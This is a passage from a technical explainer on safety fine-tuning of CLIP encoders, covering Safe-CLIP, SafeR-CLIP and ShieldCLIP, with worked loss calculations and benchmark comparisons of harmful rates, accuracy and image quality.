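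Freezing the copies also keeps the new encoders compatible with existing systems. Stable Diffusion was trained to generate images from the original text encoder's embeddings, and LLaVA's language model was trained to use those of the original image encoder. Neither would work properly with an embedding in a region that the original encoder never used. Since the targets all come from the frozen copies, a redirected embedding should land in a region that the original encoder did use. For the same reason, each new encoder can work with the original encoder for the other modality, so an engineer can replace Stable Diffusion's text encoder and change nothing else.

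### One redirection step

For example, an unsafe caption might describe a fight at a picnic. Its safe image shows an ordinary picnic, and the batch contains two other safe images, a football crowd and a kitchen. Before training, the caption has a similarity of 0.10 to the picnic, 0.20 to the crowd and 0.10 to the kitchen. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.1 gives 1, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72. The picnic's probability is 2.72/12.83 = 0.212, and the loss is −ln 0.212 = 1.551.

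The gradient pulls the caption towards the picnic with a strength of 10 × (1 − 0.212) = 7.88, and pushes it away from the crowd with a strength of 5.76 and from the kitchen with a strength of 2.12. Suppose the similarities after some training are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. The exponentials are then 20.09, 4.48 and 4.48, the picnic's probability is 0.691, and the loss is 0.369.

This calculation doesn't include the picture of the fight. The unsafe caption and the safe image are a positive pair, and the negatives are all harmless. The loss would fall from 1.551 to 0.369 even if the caption's similarity to the picture of the fight stayed at 0.35. A search through all the images would then still return the fight, because 0.35 is more than 0.30. The training relies on the caption becoming less similar to the fight as a side effect of moving towards the picnic.

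### Merging safe and unsafe content

If the two same-modality losses reached their minimum, $\mathcal{T}(t^*)$ and $\mathcal{T}(t)$ would both equal $\mathcal{T}_0(t)$. The captions about the fight and the picnic would then have the same embedding, and no classifier could distinguish them using only their embeddings. Safe and unsafe content therefore becomes harder to distinguish by embedding as training brings these losses closer to their minimum.

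In practice the merging is far from complete. A year later, some of the same researchers (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) tested this in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*. They gave Safe-CLIP the unsafe captions from the ViSU test set and had it retrieve images from a pool of both safe and unsafe ones. It ranked the matching unsafe image first 47.7% of the time, down from 68.4% for the original CLIP, and the paired safe image first only 8.0% of the time. Most of the remaining first results were probably other safe images, because in the later ShieldCLIP tests, Poppi and colleagues found that 51.4% of Safe-CLIP's first results on ViSU were harmful, compared with 90.9% for CLIP.

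These figures are poor for a search engine that should never return the unsafe image. They suggest that the encoder still has some information about what is unsafe, although the safe and unsafe images in ViSU also differ in layout and objects, which would help it tell them apart. Poppi and colleagues object to the goal of moving unsafe embeddings to safe ones, rather than to how well the training achieved it, because users may sometimes need the model to expose unsafe content.

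In an example from the ShieldCLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues gave the chat model LLaVA a picture of a sink full of red liquid. With the original encoder, LLaVA described what looked like blood and suggested that someone had been injured. With Safe-CLIP's encoder, it described a dirty sink with murky water and a spoon. The second description is inoffensive but wrong, and it would be useless to someone who had sent the picture to ask for help.

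### Retrieval results

Poppi and colleagues' original retrieval test used 5,000 quadruplets that the encoder had not trained on. They used each unsafe caption to search all the safe and unsafe images, and counted only the paired safe image as correct. Recall at 1, the share of searches in which that image came first, rose from 2.0% with CLIP to 8.0% with Safe-CLIP. Recall at 10, the share in which it was among the first ten, rose from 24.8% to 46.9%. When they searched with unsafe images for the paired safe captions, recall at 1 rose from 4.5% to 19.1%.

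Under this measure, a search fails even if a caption about a fight retrieves a harmless picture of a different picnic, which would probably satisfy a user. An 8.0% recall therefore doesn't mean that 92% of the results were unsafe.

Safe-CLIP also ranked the correct caption first for safe images more often, 45.3% of the time, up from 39.8%. Redirection was not the reason, since a variant trained only on safe data did even better. A version trained without the two cosine losses did worse on safe images (41.5%) and on unsafe ones (13.7% instead of 19.1%), but about the same on unsafe captions.

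The contrastive losses matter at least as much. While developing ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues tried a version of their newer objective with only the cosine losses. Unsafe captions never retrieved a harmful image, but unsafe images always retrieved a harmful caption, and the quality of generated images fell sharply. Testing only text-to-image retrieval would have missed both problems.

### Results on real images

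All of ViSU's unsafe images are AI-generated, so the tests on real ones are more informative. Poppi and colleagues took 1,000 unsafe images from each of three sources: the data behind the nudity classifier NudeNet, a list of pornographic web links, and the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which includes scenes of harm and discrimination. For text-to-image search, they mixed these with 10,000 harmless images. For image-to-text search, the candidates were unsafe ViSU captions and 10,000 harmless captions. They also used LLaVA, with a 13-billion-parameter language model, to describe each unsafe image, and GPT-3.5 to judge the descriptions.

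| Source of unsafe images | Unsafe image returned for an unsafe caption | Unsafe caption returned for an unsafe image | Unsafe description by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 57.1% → 8.4% | 65.6% → 28.8% | 62.6% → 26.7% |
| Pornographic web links | 55.2% → 9.8% | 57.4% → 24.7% | 46.8% → 19.4% |
| SMID | 47.8% → 16.7% | 41.4% → 34.5% | 22.2% → 11.7% |

In each cell, the first number is for the original CLIP encoder and the second for Safe-CLIP. Every rate fell. Poppi and colleagues write that the retrieval rates fell by more than 45 points for images and 30 for captions on all three sources, but by their own figures, the rates on SMID fell by only 31 and 7 points. The method seems to deal better with nudity than with subtler kinds of harm.

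Searches from images also improved less than searches from text. One likely reason is that the text queries came from ViSU, like the training captions, whereas the image queries were real photographs and the model had trained on generated images. An encoder trained to redirect generated images may redirect real ones less reliably.

The change also made LLaVA somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which uses a higher-resolution CLIP, Safe-CLIP reduced unsafe descriptions of the NudeNet images from 69.2% to 15.1%, but accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can identify the objects in a picture, fell from 87.0% to 82.8%. The score on the perception part of MME, a broader test, fell by 16%. Poppi and colleagues fairly call this a partial degradation, but a company using the model would notice it.

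### Results in image generation

To test image generation, Poppi and colleagues changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, replacing it with Safe-CLIP's. They used I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that people had written for image generators and that tend to produce inappropriate images. They generated five images per prompt and identified unsafe ones with NudeNet and a broader classifier, Q16. The share of unsafe images fell from 35.7% to 22.2%. On unsafe captions from ViSU, it fell from 26.2% to 3.6%.

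Safe-CLIP removed about 86% of the harmful images for prompts like those in its training data, but only 38% for prompts from real users. The wording of I2P's prompts may explain part of this gap. GPT-3.5 classed only 13.9% of them as unsafe, far below its figure for the ViSU captions, though a smaller classifier flagged 52.8%. Many of the prompts look harmless but still lead to harmful images. Preservation training teaches the encoder to leave the embeddings of harmless-looking text unchanged, which may be a mistake for these prompts.

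Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method, steers the generator away from a list of unsafe concepts during image generation. At its strong setting, it had a lower harmful rate than Safe-CLIP on I2P (13.5%) and a slightly higher one on ViSU (5.6%). It also reduced the quality of harmless images more. Poppi and colleagues measured this with FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs; lower is better. The original generator scored 14.7, compared with 15.7 with Safe-CLIP and 19.2 with Safe Latent Diffusion.

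Combining the two methods lowered the rate of harmful images on ViSU to 1.8% but barely changed it on I2P. With the newer Stable Diffusion v2.0, adding Safe-CLIP to the strong setting raised the I2P rate from 12.4% to 16.6%. Poppi and colleagues suspect that such strong steering doesn't work well with the changed embeddings.

Newer methods now outperform Safe-CLIP. When Poppi and colleagues retested it for the ShieldCLIP paper in 2026, its harmful rate on I2P was 21.8%, close to the original figure. ShieldCLIP reached 3.5%, and DES, another retrained text encoder, reached 3.9%. The rates were closer for LLaVA's descriptions of NudeNet images, with 14.6% for Safe-CLIP and 12.5% for ShieldCLIP.

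### What preservation misses

Same-modality preservation compares each safe item only with its own original embedding, so it can miss serious damage to the similarities between items. Suppose the original CLIP gives "two dogs on a lawn" and "three dogs on a lawn" a similarity of 0.95, which is an angle of about 18 degrees. During training, each caption moves 8 degrees towards the other. Each still has a similarity of 0.99 to its original embedding, so the preservation loss is near its minimum. But the captions are now only 2 degrees apart, with a similarity above 0.999, and an image generator that uses these embeddings will have trouble producing the right number of dogs.

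Cross-modal preservation gives some protection because it compares each caption with other images as well as its own. But it compares only items in the same batch of 128, and two captions this similar will rarely be in the same batch.

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something like this in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They measured how widely harmless prompts spread out in the embedding space before and after safety training. Several retrained text encoders, including Safe-CLIP's, packed the prompts into a smaller region. The more an encoder did this, the more often the generator got details such as counts and colours wrong. This is a correlation across a few methods, and the encoders differ in other ways too. Still, it fits the geometry, and the packing may partly explain why Safe-CLIP lost about 22 points of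 zero-shot accuracy in Yousaf and colleagues' tests for SafeR-CLIP.

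## Choosing the negative and the safe target: SafeR-CLIP

Safe-CLIP loses about 22 points of zero-shot accuracy in classifying ordinary things such as flowers, cars and pets. Yousaf and colleagues, at the University of Central Florida, attribute this to two choices in its training: which safe item each piece of unsafe content moves towards, and which items it moves away from. Their method, SafeR-CLIP, keeps Safe-CLIP's frozen copies and preservation losses but changes both choices and the order of the training examples.

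### The objection to Safe-CLIP

Yousaf and colleagues start from the claim that an unsafe caption usually has several acceptable safe counterparts. For the caption about a deadly-looking gun on a table next to a child, one of them is "A kid sitting at a table with some food". They report a cosine similarity of 0.67 between this caption and the unsafe one. Two other captions about children at tables score 0.66 and 0.65, while the bundt cake caption that ViSU assigns scores only 0.46.

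Safe-CLIP's contrastive redirection loss uses only the assigned counterpart as the positive and treats every other safe item in the batch as a negative, even if it fits well. A negative that means nearly the same as the training item is called a false negative. Contrastive learning had this problem before it was used for safety training. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) notes that a randomly drawn negative may be similar to the item it is compared with. According to *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020), false negatives slow training because they give the model contradictory objectives.

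Suppose the only safe items in a batch are the cake caption and the three captions about children at tables. (Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss compares captions with images, but this example uses the similarities between captions.) At a temperature of 0.1, the cake caption gets a probability of 0.043 and the other three get 0.351, 0.318 and 0.288. The loss then pulls the gun caption towards the cake caption with a strength of 9.57 and pushes it away from the other three with strengths of 3.51, 3.18 and 2.88. Most people would accept any of those three as a safe version of the gun caption.

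Yousaf and colleagues conclude that these false negatives and poorly matched targets disrupt the structure CLIP learned in its original training and so reduce accuracy.

The claims about counterparts are convincing, but the argument linking them to the damage is weaker. Yousaf and colleagues write that Safe-CLIP pushes valid safe alternatives apart. The redirection loss can't do this directly because the safe embeddings in it are frozen, so any damage to safe content has to come through the shared weights.

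It is also unclear how often false negatives occur. If one safe image in a hundred were an acceptable match for a given unsafe caption, a Safe-CLIP batch of 128 would contain an average of 1.3 false negatives for that caption, or 0.13 if only one in a thousand were acceptable. CLIP's original training used batches of 32,768, which must have included far more false negatives, and it still produced a good encoder. But CLIP's positives were usually the best match in the batch, whereas the cake is the worst match of the four. False negatives may be harmful mainly when the positive is also wrong.

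### The unsafe counterpart as the only negative

SafeR-CLIP's main change is to drop the other safe items from the redirection loss. The only negative is the unsafe item's own counterpart in the other modality, as the frozen copy represents it. For an unsafe image $v_i^*$, that is the unsafe caption $t_i^*$. Let $b_i = \cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t_i))$ be the image's similarity to the safe caption, and let $a_i$ be its similarity to the unsafe caption, computed in the same way. The loss is then

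$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{a_i - b_i}\right)$$

A matching loss for the text encoder compares each unsafe caption with both the unsafe and the safe image. In the picnic fight example, the caption would now move away from the picture of the fight, which Safe-CLIP's loss left out.

Yousaf and colleagues call this a relative loss, because it depends only on the difference between the two similarities. It equals InfoNCE with two candidates and a temperature of 1. If an unsafe image has a similarity of 0.30 to its unsafe caption and 0.10 to the safe one, the loss is log(1 + e^0.2) = 0.798. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss is log(1 + e^−0.2) = 0.598.

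That drop is small for a complete reversal because the printed formula has no temperature. The pull towards the safe caption and the push away from the unsafe one are always equally strong, and in this example their strength falls only from 0.55 to 0.45. With a temperature of 0.1, it would fall from 8.81 to 1.19, so the loss would mostly stop moving the image once it was closer to the safe caption. Without a temperature, the loss keeps moving the image with nearly the same strength, and the other losses have to stop it from going too far.

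The missing temperature also weakens this loss's pull, which can never exceed 1. In the picnic example, the pull in Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss was 7.88. The contrastive preservation loss, which SafeR-CLIP retains, still has a temperature. If the code follows the printed formulas, SafeR-CLIP therefore puts more weight than Safe-CLIP on preserving safe content and less on moving unsafe content, regardless of its choice of negative.

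### The nearest safe caption as the target

To replace poorly matched targets such as the cake, Yousaf and colleagues search all the safe captions in the training data for the one closest to each unsafe caption:

$$\hat{t}_i = t_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \cos(\mathcal{T}_0(t_i^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t_j))$$

The image paired with that caption, $\hat{v}_i$, becomes the new safe image. SafeR-CLIP uses this pair in place of $(v_i, t_i)$ in both the relative loss and the same-modality redirection loss. The search runs once, before training, so it adds almost no computation.

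Matching an unsafe caption with a similar safe one is meant to change the encoder as little as possible. The embedding of a caption about a gun beside a child is closer to that of a child at a table than to that of a cake, so moving it to the closer target should change the weights less. Yousaf and colleagues found that SafeR-CLIP's weights stayed closer to the original weights than Safe-CLIP's did, in both encoders, though a gentler loss would also have this effect.

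The search compares only captions, so an unsafe image moves towards the photograph whose caption best matches its own, even if another photograph looks more like it. This matters most when the generated image does not match its caption.

### Easy pairs before hard ones

The last change is to train on easier pairs first. Yousaf and colleagues sort the pairs into easy, medium and hard by the similarity of their captions, reasoning that pairs with more similar captions require smaller changes to the encoder. The first of nine passes through the data uses only easy pairs, the second adds medium ones, and the remaining seven use all the pairs.

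### Accuracy and retrieval

Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP with the same settings as SafeR-CLIP, using batches of 48 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Poppi and colleagues had used batches of 128 and a rate ten times higher. The retrained version found the right safe image for 14.5% of ViSU's unsafe captions, compared with 8.0% in the original paper, so retraining did not weaken the baseline.

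| Test | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of 11 datasets | 74.3% | 52.2% | 60.2% |
| NSFWCaps: unsafe caption finds its safe image | 3.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| NSFWCaps: unsafe image finds its safe caption | 7.9% | 47.1% | 72.3% |
| ViSU: unsafe caption finds its safe image | 2.8% | 14.5% | 27.9% |
| ViSU: unsafe image finds its safe caption | 5.5% | 23.8% | 24.6% |

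The 11 classification datasets are ImageNet, four harder variants of it, and collections of everyday objects, pets, flowers, cars, human actions and textures. On the flowers dataset, which has 102 classes, accuracy fell from 77.7% with CLIP to 43.6% with Safe-CLIP, then recovered to 52.3% with SafeR-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP is clearly better than Safe-CLIP, but its average accuracy is still 14 points below CLIP's 74%, which is a large loss for a method meant to reconcile safety with performance.

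Poppi and colleagues, who developed Safe-CLIP, later also found SafeR-CLIP more accurate than Safe-CLIP, on all six datasets they tested for the ShieldCLIP paper. Average accuracy was 80.2% for CLIP, 73.4% for Safe-CLIP and 77.1% for SafeR-CLIP. The losses are smaller than in the first comparison, perhaps because several of these datasets require broader distinctions, such as between a dog and a truck.

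The largest gain is on NSFWCaps, where the share of unsafe captions that find their safe image more than doubles, probably partly because its pairs match closely. On ViSU, moving the gun caption to a child at a table does not count as a success. Yousaf and colleagues also report fewer unsafe results when searching real pornographic and violent images, but the ShieldCLIP tests showed the opposite for searches that start from an image.

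The method also works on a SigLIP encoder, the type that many newer chat models use. Average accuracy on the same 11 datasets was 83.8% for the original SigLIP, 71.3% after Safe-CLIP's training and 76.6% after SafeR-CLIP's. In the chat model LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the retrained SigLIP encoder reduced the rate of unsafe answers on the NudeNet images from 19.6% to 9.4%. The model's score on each of three general tests fell by between one and four points.

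### What each change contributes

Yousaf and colleagues added the three changes one at a time and tested the result on ViSU and the 11 classification datasets.

| Training | Zero-shot accuracy | Unsafe caption finds its safe image | Unsafe image finds its safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 14.5% | 23.8% |
| + relative loss | 56.4% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| + nearest safe target | 58.6% | 27.9% | 25.0% |
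| + easy pairs first | 60.2% | 27.9% | 24.6% |

The relative loss accounts for 4.2 of the 8 points of recovered accuracy, the nearest targets for 2.2 and the training order for 1.6. The relative loss also accounts for all of the improvement in finding safe images from unsafe captions.

Yousaf and colleagues credit the gain from the relative loss to the removal of false negatives. The new loss does drop the other safe items as negatives, but it also adds the unsafe counterpart as a negative and removes the temperature. Adding the unsafe counterpart could explain the better retrieval by itself, since the unsafe image often outranks the safe one in a search. Removing the temperature could explain some of the better accuracy, by weakening redirection relative to preservation.

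A more direct test would keep Safe-CLIP's loss and remove only the negatives that closely resemble the unsafe caption. *False Negative Cancellation* removed likely false negatives in ordinary contrastive learning and found that they had a significant effect. Nobody seems to have tried this in safety training. SafeR-CLIP doesn't remove false negatives entirely, because its contrastive preservation loss still treats every other safe item in the batch as a negative.

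The evidence about targets is cleaner because that step changes only the targets. It supports the claim that ViSU's assigned counterparts do some harm, though 2.2 points is a modest share of what Safe-CLIP lost. Using the nearest targets in the cross-modal loss alone gave 58.2% accuracy, compared with 60.2% when both redirection losses used them. It also reduced the share of unsafe images matched to their safe caption from 24.6% to 18.7%.

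Averaging the nearest two or three safe counterparts to form the target gave accuracies of 59.6% and 59.9%, slightly below using the single nearest, and made retrieval from unsafe images worse. The accuracy differences are small enough to be noise, since every training run used the same random seed. But even if many safe counterparts are acceptable, these results give no reason to average several instead of using the nearest one.

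The gain from the training order is hard to interpret because leaving hard pairs out of the first two passes also means the model trains on them less. Training less on the pairs that need the largest changes might preserve accuracy in any order.

The choice of negatives and targets can't fully explain the damage, because accuracy falls to 67.3% even when Yousaf and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on safe pairs alone, with no redirection. Adding Safe-CLIP's redirection lowers accuracy by another 15.1 points, and SafeR-CLIP's three changes together recover about half of that.

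### Image generation

SafeR-CLIP improved accuracy but did not make image generation consistently safer than Safe-CLIP did. On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion v1.4 had a harmful rate of 37.1% with its original text encoder, 16.1% with the retrained Safe-CLIP and 16.0% with SafeR-CLIP. In the ShieldCLIP tests, SafeR-CLIP had a lower harmful rate than Safe-CLIP on I2P (16.8% against 21.8%) but a higher one on unsafe captions from ViSU (6.9% against 4.1%).

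In their July 2026 follow-up on the illusion of high utility, Yousaf and colleagues found that SafeR-CLIP, which ties with Safe-CLIP on safety, follows harmless prompts only slightly more faithfully. They used TIFA, which breaks a prompt into questions about details such as objects, colours and counts, and checks the answers against the generated image. The original generator scored 76.3, Safe-CLIP 60.1 and SafeR-CLIP 60.7. On GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in the right numbers and colours, the scores were 60.8, 39.1 and 39.5. When a prompt asked for two objects, the original generator drew both correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with about 9% with either of the safer encoders.

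Classification uses both encoders, while Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses only the text encoder, so much of the recovered accuracy may have come from preserving the image encoder better. Another cause, according to the follow-up, is that SafeR-CLIP keeps Safe-CLIP's same-modality preservation loss, which does not stop harmless captions from crowding together.

Yousaf and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training of DES, another retrained text encoder. They measured the spread $S$ of a batch of B harmless prompts as the average squared distance of their embeddings $z_i$ from the batch mean $\bar{z}$, and added a penalty whenever the spread fell below that of the original encoder, $S_0$:

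$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_0 - S)$$

This one term raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, while the average success rate of attempts to produce unsafe images rose only from 1.0% to 1.1%. The experiment covered only sexual content, and DES starts from a much better score than SafeR-CLIP. But the experiment changed the spread directly instead of comparing finished encoders, so it is stronger evidence that crowding harms image generation than the earlier correlation was. Choosing better targets for unsafe captions does not prevent harmless captions from crowding together.

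## Labelling the image and the text separately: ShieldCLIP

Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP treat every generated caption and image as unsafe, so they also move harmless ones. ShieldCLIP moves only the captions and images labelled unsafe. Poppi and colleagues developed it as an extension of Safe-CLIP and trained it on ViSUv2, in which each generated caption and image has its own label.

### The four safety states

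Two labels give four possible states for a generated pair, and the training differs in each.

| Caption | Image | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps both in place and matched to each other |
| Unsafe | Safe | Moves the caption and keeps the image in place |
| Safe | Unsafe | Moves the image and keeps the caption in place |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Moves both and keeps them matched to each other |

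As before, $v$ and $t$ are a photograph and its human-written caption, but $v^*$ and $t^*$ are now the generated image and caption, whether or not they are harmful. The losses are built from two Safe-CLIP terms. $L_{\cos}$ is the negative average cosine similarity between paired embeddings, and $L_{\text{NCE}}$ is InfoNCE computed in both directions.

Photographs and their captions always count as safe, so training preserves them with the same kinds of loss as in Safe-CLIP. Training also keeps each safe generated item close to its original embedding. If both parts of a generated pair are safe, it adds $L_{\text{NCE}}$ to keep them matched. Training would treat a pair that is harmful only in combination the same way, because each part counts as safe on its own.

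An unsafe item moves towards the real item of the same kind:

$$L_{\text{redir}} = \underbrace{L_{\cos}(\mathcal{V}(v^*), \mathcal{V}_0(v))}_{\text{unsafe images}} + \underbrace{L_{\cos}(\mathcal{T}(t^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t))}_{\text{unsafe captions}}$$

Safe-CLIP also used a contrastive loss to pull each unsafe caption towards the photograph. ShieldCLIP drops that term. In a mixed pair, it matches the unsafe part to its own safe partner, which stays frozen:

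$$L_{\text{mix}} = \underbrace{L_{\text{NCE}}(\mathcal{V}(v^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t^*))}_{\text{only the image is unsafe}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{NCE}}(\mathcal{T}(t^*), \mathcal{V}_0(v^*))}_{\text{only the caption is unsafe}}$$

If both parts are unsafe, a coherence term keeps them matched while they move:

$$L_{\text{coh}} = L_{\text{NCE}}(\mathcal{T}(t^*), \mathcal{V}(v^*))$$

This is the only term that uses no frozen encoder. It would not make the model safer by itself, because the original CLIP already matches a violent caption to its violent picture. But it is compatible with redirection, because if the caption's embedding reached $\mathcal{T}_0(t)$ and the image's reached $\mathcal{V}_0(v)$, the two would match as well as the real caption and photograph do.

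The total loss is a weighted sum. The terms for preserving real pairs, preserving safe generated items and redirection each have a weight of 0.1, while $L_{\text{mix}}$ and $L_{\text{coh}}$ each have a weight of 0.25.

### One mixed pair

Suppose a photograph has the caption "A man works at his desk". The language model rewrites this as "A man forges invoices at his desk", and the image generator draws an ordinary office. Only the new caption is unsafe, but Safe-CLIP would move the embeddings of both the caption and the image.

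ShieldCLIP's training compares the generated office's current embedding with its original one. Their similarity starts at 1, so this loss starts at its minimum. The loss has an effect only if changes to the encoder's weights begin to shift the embedding, in which case it moves the embedding back towards the original.

Two terms act on the caption. The redirection term pulls it towards "A man works at his desk", and the similarity between the two might be 0.70. The mixed term matches the caption to the generated office image. If the caption's similarity is 0.28 to that image and 0.12 and 0.10 to the harmless images from two other mixed pairs, then at a temperature of 0.1 the office image gets a probability of 0.731, and the caption-to-image half of the mixed loss is 0.313. With weights of 0.1 and 0.25, the two terms add up to 0.1 × (−0.70) + 0.25 × 0.313 = 0.008.

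After some training, the caption's similarity to the real caption might be 0.90, and its similarities to the three images 0.27, 0.10 and 0.08. The mixed loss is then 0.287 and the weighted sum is −0.018. Most of the fall in the weighted sum comes from redirection. The mixed loss was low from the start because the generator had drawn the office from this caption. In a case like this, the mixed loss mainly keeps the caption close to a harmless picture while redirection moves it.

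Using a generated image as a target is risky, and Safe-CLIP never does it. If the classifiers missed something harmful in the image, training would align a harmful caption with a harmful image and also preserve that image's embedding. An image must pass both classifiers, which limits this risk, but annotators still disagreed with 19% of the image labels they checked.

### How much comes from the data and how much from the losses

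ShieldCLIP differs from Safe-CLIP in both its data and its losses. To separate the effects of these two changes, Poppi and colleagues trained each method on each dataset. To train Safe-CLIP on ViSUv2, they ignored the labels and treated everything generated as unsafe. To train ShieldCLIP on ViSU, they first labelled the captions and images with the tools they had used for ViSUv2. The table gives harmful rates.

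| Method and training data | Generation, I2P | Generation, ViSUv2 | Text-to-image search, ViSUv2 | Image-to-text search, ViSUv2 | Image-to-text search, ViSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP, ViSU | 21.8% | 6.1% | 62.9% | 71.2% | 57.7% |
| Safe-CLIP, ViSUv2 | 8.1% | 1.3% | 34.9% | 15.2% | 59.9% |
| ShieldCLIP, ViSU | 7.4% | 2.2% | 34.5% | 19.1% | 21.0% |
| ShieldCLIP, ViSUv2 | 3.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 20.8% | 22.6% |

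With its original text encoder, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced harmful images at rates of 38.1% on I2P prompts and 25.4% on ViSUv2 prompts. On I2P, changing either the data or the losses alone removes nearly two thirds of the harmful images that remain with Safe-CLIP. Changing both removes 84%, so the two changes seem to fix largely different faults. On ViSUv2, most of the gain comes from the new data, which lower the rate from 6.1% to 1.3%. Adding the new losses lowers it only slightly further, to 1.0%.

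In image-to-text search, by contrast, Safe-CLIP trained on the new data has the lowest harmful rate on ViSUv2, but it does no better on ViSU than it did without that data. ShieldCLIP's harmful rate stays between 19% and 23% on both test sets, whichever dataset it trained on.

The experiment is good, but each of its two changes includes several smaller ones. "New data" covers newer generators, more kinds of harm and better-matched rewrites. "New losses" includes the separate labels, because ShieldCLIP's losses depend on them. Each combination has only one reported result, so a difference as small as that between 1.3% and 1.0% could be noise.

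### Ignoring the labels

A further set of tests kept ViSUv2 and changed how ShieldCLIP's training used the labels or the losses.

| Variant | Generation, I2P | Text-to-image search, ViSUv2 | Image-to-text search, ViSUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 3.5% | 20.8% |
| Everything generated counts as unsafe | 6.7% | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Mixed pairs count as unsafe in both parts | 6.2% | 11.8% | 28.3% |
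| No coherence term | 6.0% | 5.3% | 22.4% |
| No mixed term, coherence term on all generated pairs | 8.1% | 14.9% | 37.1% |

Mislabelling only the mixed pairs does nearly as much damage as ignoring all the labels. That makes sense, since mixed pairs are 39% of the generated data and pairs that are safe in both parts are only 9%. On I2P, Safe-CLIP with the new data had a harmful rate of 8.1%. ShieldCLIP's losses lower this to 6.7% without the labels and to 3.5% with them.

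Protecting harmless content makes an encoder safer. Poppi and colleagues argue that this is because uniform labels give conflicting supervision. In the invoice example, training would have to move an ordinary generated image of an office while keeping similar photographs in place. Both kinds of image are harmless, so the encoder would have to tell them apart by something irrelevant, such as the look of generated images.

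The labels were originally meant to spare harmless content, but these tests do not measure whether they do. The tests report only harmful rates, with no accuracy or image quality results for the variants.

Removing the coherence term also raises every harmful rate, even though the term doesn't involve safety. This may be because pairs with two unsafe parts, which make up over half of the generated data, would then have no contrastive loss.

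### What the contrastive terms are for

When Poppi and colleagues trained ShieldCLIP with only cosine losses, the harmful rate was 0.0% in text-to-image search and 100.0% in image-to-text search. FID rose from 17.8 to 80.3, and the average CLIP similarity between a prompt and its image fell from 0.255 to 0.096. Only 2.8% of the images generated from unsafe prompts were harmful, but that means little because the images barely resembled the prompts.

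The cause is probably what each loss rewards. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) explains that InfoNCE's numerator brings matching items together and its denominator spreads embeddings out. A cosine loss only brings matching items together. CLIP's captions and images also occupy separate regions of the embedding space, so even a good match has a fairly low similarity. A caption can therefore lower its cosine loss by moving towards images in general.

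Suppose a caption has a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.15 to each of two others. If the caption's embedding then moves towards the middle of all the images, so that the similarities become 0.60, 0.59 and 0.59, the cosine loss improves from −0.30 to −0.60. But the caption is now almost as similar to the other images as to its own, so the InfoNCE loss at a temperature of 0.1 rises from 0.369 to 1.033. Training with the cosine loss alone would therefore encourage this move, even though it would increase the InfoNCE loss.

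Theory also supports this. Ren and Li (2023), in *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning*, proved that a simple linear image-text model trained only on matching pairs can align the two kinds of embedding while squeezing nearly all the variation into one direction. Adding negatives keeps the other directions in use. The proof does not apply directly to ShieldCLIP, because their model starts from random weights, whereas ShieldCLIP starts from a trained CLIP and has frozen targets.

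A distortion that shifts whole groups could also produce both the 0.0% and the 100.0% scores. If unsafe captions ended up closer to images than safe captions did, an unsafe image would always retrieve an unsafe caption. If photographs also ended up closer to captions than unsafe images did, an unsafe caption would never retrieve an unsafe image.

### The trade-off between safety and image quality

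ShieldCLIP's loss weights control the trade-off between safety and image quality. The table shows harmful rates on ViSUv2 and FID on harmless prompts. Lower is better for both.

| Weights | Text-to-image search | Image-to-text search | Generation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preservation | 18.9% | 34.5% | 3.3% | 15.1 |
| Moderate preservation | 11.4% | 33.9% | 2.4% | 15.5 |
| Chosen weights | 3.5% | 20.8% | 1.0% | 17.8 |
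| Moderate redirection | 2.1% | 10.9% | 0.8% | 18.1 |
| Strong redirection | 1.5% | 8.2% | 0.7% | 19.6 |

The original generator has an FID of 14.7 and Safe-CLIP has 15.7, so ShieldCLIP's chosen weights reduce image quality about three times as much as Safe-CLIP does. This loss is partly due to the choice of weights. With strong preservation, ShieldCLIP has a better FID than Safe-CLIP and still generates about half as many harmful images on ViSUv2 prompts. Safe-CLIP trained on ViSUv2 might close the gap in harmful images, but the comparison does not include its FID.

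Poppi and colleagues chose the middle row as a balance, but the best choice depends on the product. Moving from their chosen weights to moderate redirection nearly halves the harmful rate in image-to-text search and raises FID by only 0.3, though prompts and images also match slightly less well. A company that runs a search engine would probably prefer moderate redirection.

FID may also understate the damage. Yousaf and colleagues found that the retrained text encoder DES improved FID from 17.2 to 16.2, while its score on detailed questions about the images fell by 6.2%, and by 13.0% for questions about food. FID compares only overall statistics, so a realistic picture of the wrong meal hardly worsens the score. ShieldCLIP has no published score on such questions, but its preservation losses include the item-by-item cosine comparison that Yousaf and colleagues blame for letting harmless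 prompts crowd together.

ShieldCLIP loses little accuracy in zero-shot classification. It averages 78.6% on the team's six datasets, less than two points below the original CLIP and higher than SafeR-CLIP or Safe-CLIP. The largest drop is again for food, with accuracy on Food-101 falling from 88.1% to 79.5%.

### Checking the harmful rates

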